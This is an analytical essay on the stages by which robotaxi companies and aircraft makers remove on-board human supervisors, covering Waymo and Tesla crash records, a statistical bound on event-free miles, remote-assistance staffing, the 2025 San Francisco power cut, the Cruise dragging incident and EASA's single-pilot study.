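Google tested a supervised motorway system on its own employees in about 2013 and found some of them using phones, putting on make-up or sleeping. It gave up on selling such a system and worked on cars that need no driver. If supervised driving is most dangerous when failures are rare but not yet negligible, as in the earlier arithmetic, a company can keep customers out of that stage by selling the car only once it no longer needs supervision.

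Waymo, the successor to Google's self-driving car project, provides the best evidence that skipping stages can work. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. No comparable independent study shows such a benefit for partial automation. The result applies only to the driverless cars in that study, and another company that skipped the same stages might do much worse.

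Waymo also relied on human supervision for years, using test drivers as other developers do, and put them behind the wheel at the stage when their attention mattered most. Test drivers can also lose concentration, but a company can train them, limit their shifts, watch them on camera and dismiss those who look at their phones. A manufacturer can do very little of this with its customers.

The main argument for keeping supervised systems on sale is that people can use them now in ordinary cars on ordinary roads, while driverless taxis serve a limited number of cities. Their sales also pay for further development, and they produce driving data from far more places than a test fleet could visit. In *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road*, IIHS accepts such systems only if they share control with the driver and don't work where they are unsafe.

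For commuters outside those cities, the alternative to partial automation is driving by hand in a car with automatic emergency braking, which already provides most of the measured safety benefit. A ban would therefore mainly reduce their comfort, unless Tesla's claims for its newer system hold up under independent study. Keeping the supervised stage is easier to justify as a way to develop automation than as a way to prevent crashes today, and the customers who take part do a test driver's job without the training.

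## Removing the on-board supervisor

A test driver in a robotaxi brakes when the software misses something, gets the car moving when it is stuck, and deals with passengers and police after a crash. When a company removes the driver, remote staff can do some of this work, but they can seldom act fast enough to correct a failure the software doesn't report, so the software has to avoid crashes without help. Test drivers can fail too, as one did in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, so removing them may sacrifice less protection than it seems. The company still needs a way to tell when the car no longer needs a test driver.

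### How Waymo and Tesla withdrew the human

Waymo began regular tests with no one in the driver's seat near Phoenix in 2017, at first with an employee in the back. It opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo had driverless services in 13 US metropolitan areas by September 2026, and cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco and 900 in Los Angeles. In each new city, Waymo starts again with people at the wheel to map the streets and test the car.

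Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee monitoring from the passenger seat, who could stop the car but was badly placed to steer it. On some trips the monitor sat behind the wheel instead. In January 2026 Tesla removed the monitors from some Austin cars. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* reports that observers noticed other Teslas driving behind these cars. Nobody confirmed what the following cars were for. Someone in a following car can see a mistake and arrive quickly afterwards, but can't prevent a crash unless they can control the car in front.

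By August the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without monitors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi Fleet Might Finally Be Driving Around Austin Unsupervised*). On 3 September Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified the car under federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Tesla can put a driver back behind the wheel of a Model Y if a problem appears, but it can't do that in a Cybercab, although it does test prototypes fitted with steering wheels. In the San Francisco Bay Area, California's permit rules still require Tesla to have a safety monitor in every car (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

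| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless rides open to the public | From October 2020 | From January 2026 |
| Cars | About 4,000 (October 2026) | 1,302 registered in Texas (November 2026) |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million (to June 2026) | 3.1 million (to 18 October 2026) |
| Remote staff | Advise the software | Advise it, and can drive slowly |

The fleet sizes are not directly comparable. Waymo's total comes from UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*, which relays press reports. Tesla's comes from the Texas state register, which also listed 1,297 Waymo cars, according to Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026). A registered car may not be in service, and the register doesn't record whether anyone from the company is on board.

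Tesla's latest mileage claim, announced on 2 December, is 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that included miles with monitors, but it probably did. Tesla's driverless cars averaged about 47,000 miles a day between early September and mid-October, and would have needed more than 150,000 a day after that to reach 10 million alone.

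### The crash records

El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives Waymo's own results for five cities to the end of June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had about 180 of these crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95% less frequent. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404.

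These figures look better partly because taxis often drive empty, with nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. Empty cars can't account for the whole difference, because injury crashes with pedestrians were also 93% less frequent, and a pedestrian is no safer in front of an empty car. The IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues also found a large benefit when it counted police-reportable crashes, which don't require an injury.

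Tesla's record is much shorter. Its safety report shows no injuries, no airbag deployments and no pedestrians or cyclists hit in 3.1 million driverless miles, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over that distance. The safety report excludes miles driven with monitors on board.

AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* counts 43 crash reports for Tesla's robotaxis in federal filings, with a median speed before the crash of 1 mph and none on a motorway. The highest speed was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. Four further Cybercab crashes happened with test drivers on board, one of them at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway. Tesla withheld the descriptions of all four.

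A system can also drive dangerously without crashing. *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026) describes a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast past schools. NHTSA began to consider the petition in October. It lists no crashes, and the petitioner's evidence is three videos. If the allegation is true, the cars may have avoided hitting a child only by luck.

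### How many miles are enough?

Suppose a certain kind of crash happens at random, at a rate of r per mile. The chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, because a higher rate would make a clean record less likely still:

**e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n**

A company whose cars have driven one million miles without a death can rule out only death rates above 3 per million miles, or 300 per 100 million. US traffic as a whole has recently had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so the company's record is compatible with cars 250 times as deadly as the US average.

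To show by this method that its cars kill no more often than human drivers, a company would need 250 million miles without a death. Waymo's fleet drove about four million miles a week in February 2026, and at that pace it would need more than a year to cover the distance. One death raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n and the requirement to nearly 400 million miles. Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo. Hardly anyone would blame the software for that death, but a company that leaves out such deaths must also leave them out of the human figure.

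More frequent events give an answer sooner. The table uses Tesla's estimates for human drivers, except for deaths.

| Event | Human drivers, per million miles | Event-free miles needed to match them |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | 2.9 | 1.0 million |
| Airbag deployment | 1.3 | 2.3 million |
| Pedestrian or cyclist hit | About 0.17 | About 18 million |
| Death | 0.012 | 250 million |

Injury crashes and airbag deployments are therefore the most useful events for deciding on the next stage, because they are serious enough to matter and common enough for a small fleet to measure within months. Scrapes in car parks are even more common, but how well a car parks may not indicate how well it avoids fatal crashes.

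*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reported Tesla's July figure, but the distance was too short to show much. Even if "notable" covered every injury, the true rate could have been as high as 7.9 injury crashes per million miles, 2.7 times Tesla's estimate for human drivers. By early September, Tesla had removed most of its monitors outside California. It announced its millionth driverless mile on the day it launched the Cybercab. A million miles without an injury crash would be just about enough to show that the injury crash rate was no higher than that of human drivers, but far too few to show the same for more serious harm.

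By mid-October the bound had fallen to about 1.0 per million miles, roughly a third of the human rate. That is real evidence, though only for the slow streets where the cars had driven. The fleet had also driven very little in some places. More than two million of the miles were in Austin and only 46,262 in Miami. The bound for Miami alone is 65 per million miles, or 22 times the human rate. For the 113,000 miles driven in rain, it is nine times the human rate. Combining the cities makes sense only if the car drives about equally well in all of them, which a company needs to find out when it enters a new one.

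The method can also delay a safe car. A car five times as safe as a human driver would still have about a 45% chance of an injury crash in its first million miles. If it had one, its developer would have to collect more driving data.

Before removing the test driver, a company can learn from the moments when the driver takes over. Waymo's engineers simulated what would have happened if the driver had not stepped in. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) reported 18 actual collisions or other contacts and another 29 in simulation, over 6.1 million miles with drivers and 65,000 without. An ordinary crash count would have missed more than half of these contacts. The simulated count depends on how the simulated road users behave, since a real cyclist might have swerved. Tesla's monitored miles could provide similar evidence, but its safety report leaves them out.

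### Advising the car and driving it

Both companies moved part of the on-board supervisor's job to remote staff. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 people on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, according to Waymo (2026). Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half worked in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. These workers only respond to the software's queries. Only a US-based team that responds to crashes could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

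This is remote assistance, and a slow connection does limited harm because the car can wait for an answer. A wrong answer can do more harm. techyes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* mentions several safety incidents connected with remote workers, including one in Austin in which a Waymo drove past a school bus that had its stop arm out. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that regulators should therefore judge the car and its remote assistant as one system. Waymo's crash rates already measure the two together in a sense, since they include any crashes that remote staff's mistakes contributed to.

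Tesla also allows remote driving, which it called a last resort in a letter of 26 March 2026 to Senator Edward Markey. TechSpot reports that an operator can take control only at 2 mph or less, and can then drive at up to 10 mph. At 10 mph a car covers 4.5 metres per second, so if the video arrives half a second late, the car is already more than two metres beyond the place the operator sees. The low speed limits the damage such errors can do but doesn't prevent them.

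Remote operators crashed two Tesla robotaxis in Austin, both with a monitor behind the wheel and no passengers. The crashes came to light in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting its reports to NHTSA. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, the first happened in July 2025 after the monitor asked for help. The remote operator took over, sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, another operator drove into a barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph.

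In each case two people were supervising and neither prevented the crash. The monitor may have assumed that the operator could see the obstacle, an easy mistake just after handing over the controls. By November, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical newsletter, counted five interventions by remote operators in the crash reports. This is one reader's count, and nobody can turn it into a rate without knowing how often remote operators drive.

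No common standard governs remote help for driverless cars. Senator Markey's office questioned seven companies and argued that a car with nobody on board needs far stricter rules for remote help than one with a safety driver. Axios notes that the companies set different limits on acceptable network delay.

### One worker for many cars

A safety driver looks after one car, so adding cars never overloads the drivers already at work. Remote workers share a fleet, and the number a company needs depends on how often the cars ask for help:

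**workers busy on average = cars × requests per hour × minutes per request ÷ 60**

If 1,000 cars each request one minute of help every two hours, they occupy about eight workers (1,000 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 60). If something makes every car request help six times an hour, they occupy 100 workers.

Eight workers would not be enough, because eight is an average and requests arrive unevenly. A car has to wait if its request arrives while every worker is busy. The standard formula for call centres, which assumes that requests arrive at random and vary in length, gives these results for the quiet case.

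| Workers on duty | Share of requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 76% | 68 s |
| 10 | 49% | 18 s |
| 12 | 18% | 3 s |

Twelve people would look like generous staffing on an ordinary day. They can answer 12 requests a minute, but in the bad case 100 arrive every minute. As long as requests keep coming at that rate, the queue will keep growing unless there are at least 100 workers.

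The queue in a real fleet is limited, because a car that is already waiting makes no new requests. With 12 workers, the number of stopped cars would still pass 550 in the first ten minutes and climb towards 880. Only about 120 cars would then be moving at any moment, and each request would take over 70 minutes to clear.

Waymo's ratio of 70 remote agents to 3,000 cars is consistent with cars that rarely need help. If all the cars were on the road and each request took one minute, 70 people could handle at most 1.4 requests per car per hour. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, seems to have needed more help. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said in 2023 that its cars had remote help 2% to 4% of the time, which would keep 20 to 40 workers busy for every 1,000 cars.

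### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage produced a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog. Some cars waited so long for a response that they added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service, had the cars pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves.

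Waymo's account leaves out the consequences for other people, which came up at a city hearing in March 2026. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county's transport authority (SFCTA), reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one that caused the outage. The authority also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That may be a count of stoppages rather than cars, since Bloomberg estimated the whole San Francisco fleet at only a little over 1,200 nine months later.

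The queue calculation explains this pattern, but Waymo's published numbers don't quite fit it. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute check within the same six hours, the checks would have occupied about 19 workers. Waymo had about 70 on duty two months later, though for all its cities. So the checks must have taken much longer than a minute or come in sharp bursts, or a large share of the requests must have come from cars stuck in traffic rather than cars making a crossing. Waymo's mention of a spike suggests bursts. At the hearing, the company declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to cars or how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, so outsiders can't do the calculation properly.

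A comment from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, and that remote assistance may struggle with this if it treats each car separately. A worker could correctly tell one car to proceed, but another stalled car might be in its way. Stopping to wait for advice is a sensible fallback when a single car needs help, but it works badly when hundreds need the same help at once, as can happen in a power cut, a flood or a phone network failure.

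Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars ask humans for confirmation less often. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days. After the outage, it began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, which removes human supervision from one more decision. This should prevent the same backlog if the cars were already right nearly every time they asked, but Waymo hasn't published how often the human said no.

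### Cruise and the seconds after a crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi with nobody on board. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as it was designed to do after a minor crash. It dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

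Few drivers could have avoided the first impact. The car then moved again to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, because its software had not recognised that someone was underneath it. A person in the driving seat would almost certainly have known that they had hit a pedestrian, and would have stayed where they were. Remote staff could not have kept the car still, because it moved off again within seconds. A crash count also records the event as one collision, whatever the car does afterwards.

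Cruise then failed to tell regulators clearly about the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company recalled the software in all 950 of its cars so that they would remain stopped after a similar collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Neither Cruise's earlier testing nor the millions of miles its cars had driven without a driver before the collision had exposed the flaw.

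### One pilot in the cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed a stage in which one pilot flies alone during cruise, supervising the autopilot, while the other sleeps on board for up to two and a half hours. Long-haul flights could then operate with fewer pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) presents the results.

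Pilots are already allowed to nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly before taking control. The proposal would make these rests much longer. Earlier research suggests that sleep inertia, the grogginess after sleep, can last for up to 35 minutes. The takeover times in the driving experiments were a few seconds.

The simulator results were better than this suggests. Crews handled an engine fire about as well when one pilot had been resting as when both had been at work, and the researchers measured no effect of sleep inertia, but they had few participants and warned against reading much into the results. Crews also said they found it hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest. In a second simulator, most of the pilots struggled to follow the procedure for the recovery period, and several thought a fixed wait unrealistic, especially when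 the captain had been resting. One pilot who was alone when a passenger fell ill chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot came back.

Rutten and colleagues examined what the second pilot does and what would replace it. An earlier simulation suggested that a pilot takes about 90 seconds, on average, to notice that the other has become incapacitated. Cameras and heart-rate sensors are less reliable, particularly when the illness is subtle. Software that looks for unusual control inputs is of little use during cruise, when a healthy pilot may touch nothing for an hour. The researchers also found no adequate substitute for cross-checking, in which each pilot catches the other's errors. Toilet breaks are another problem, because healthy pilots take them slightly more than two hours apart on average, and a pilot alone at the controls cannot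 leave the seat.

The manufacturers gave the researchers no details of the systems that were supposed to fill these gaps, so nobody could assess them. EASA therefore did not endorse the stage. It concluded that today's cockpits can't be shown to be as safe with one pilot in the cruise as with two, which is weaker than finding that they would be dangerous. The study also found no economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours.

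EASA has chosen to have manufacturers develop the new monitoring and workload aids in cockpits that still have two pilots. If a sensor fails to detect that one pilot is ill, the other can take over, and EASA learns how often the sensor misses what a human sees. EASA could hardly have relied on a clean record instead, because fatal airliner accidents are so rare that 3 ÷ n would require an enormous number of flights, all with passengers on board.
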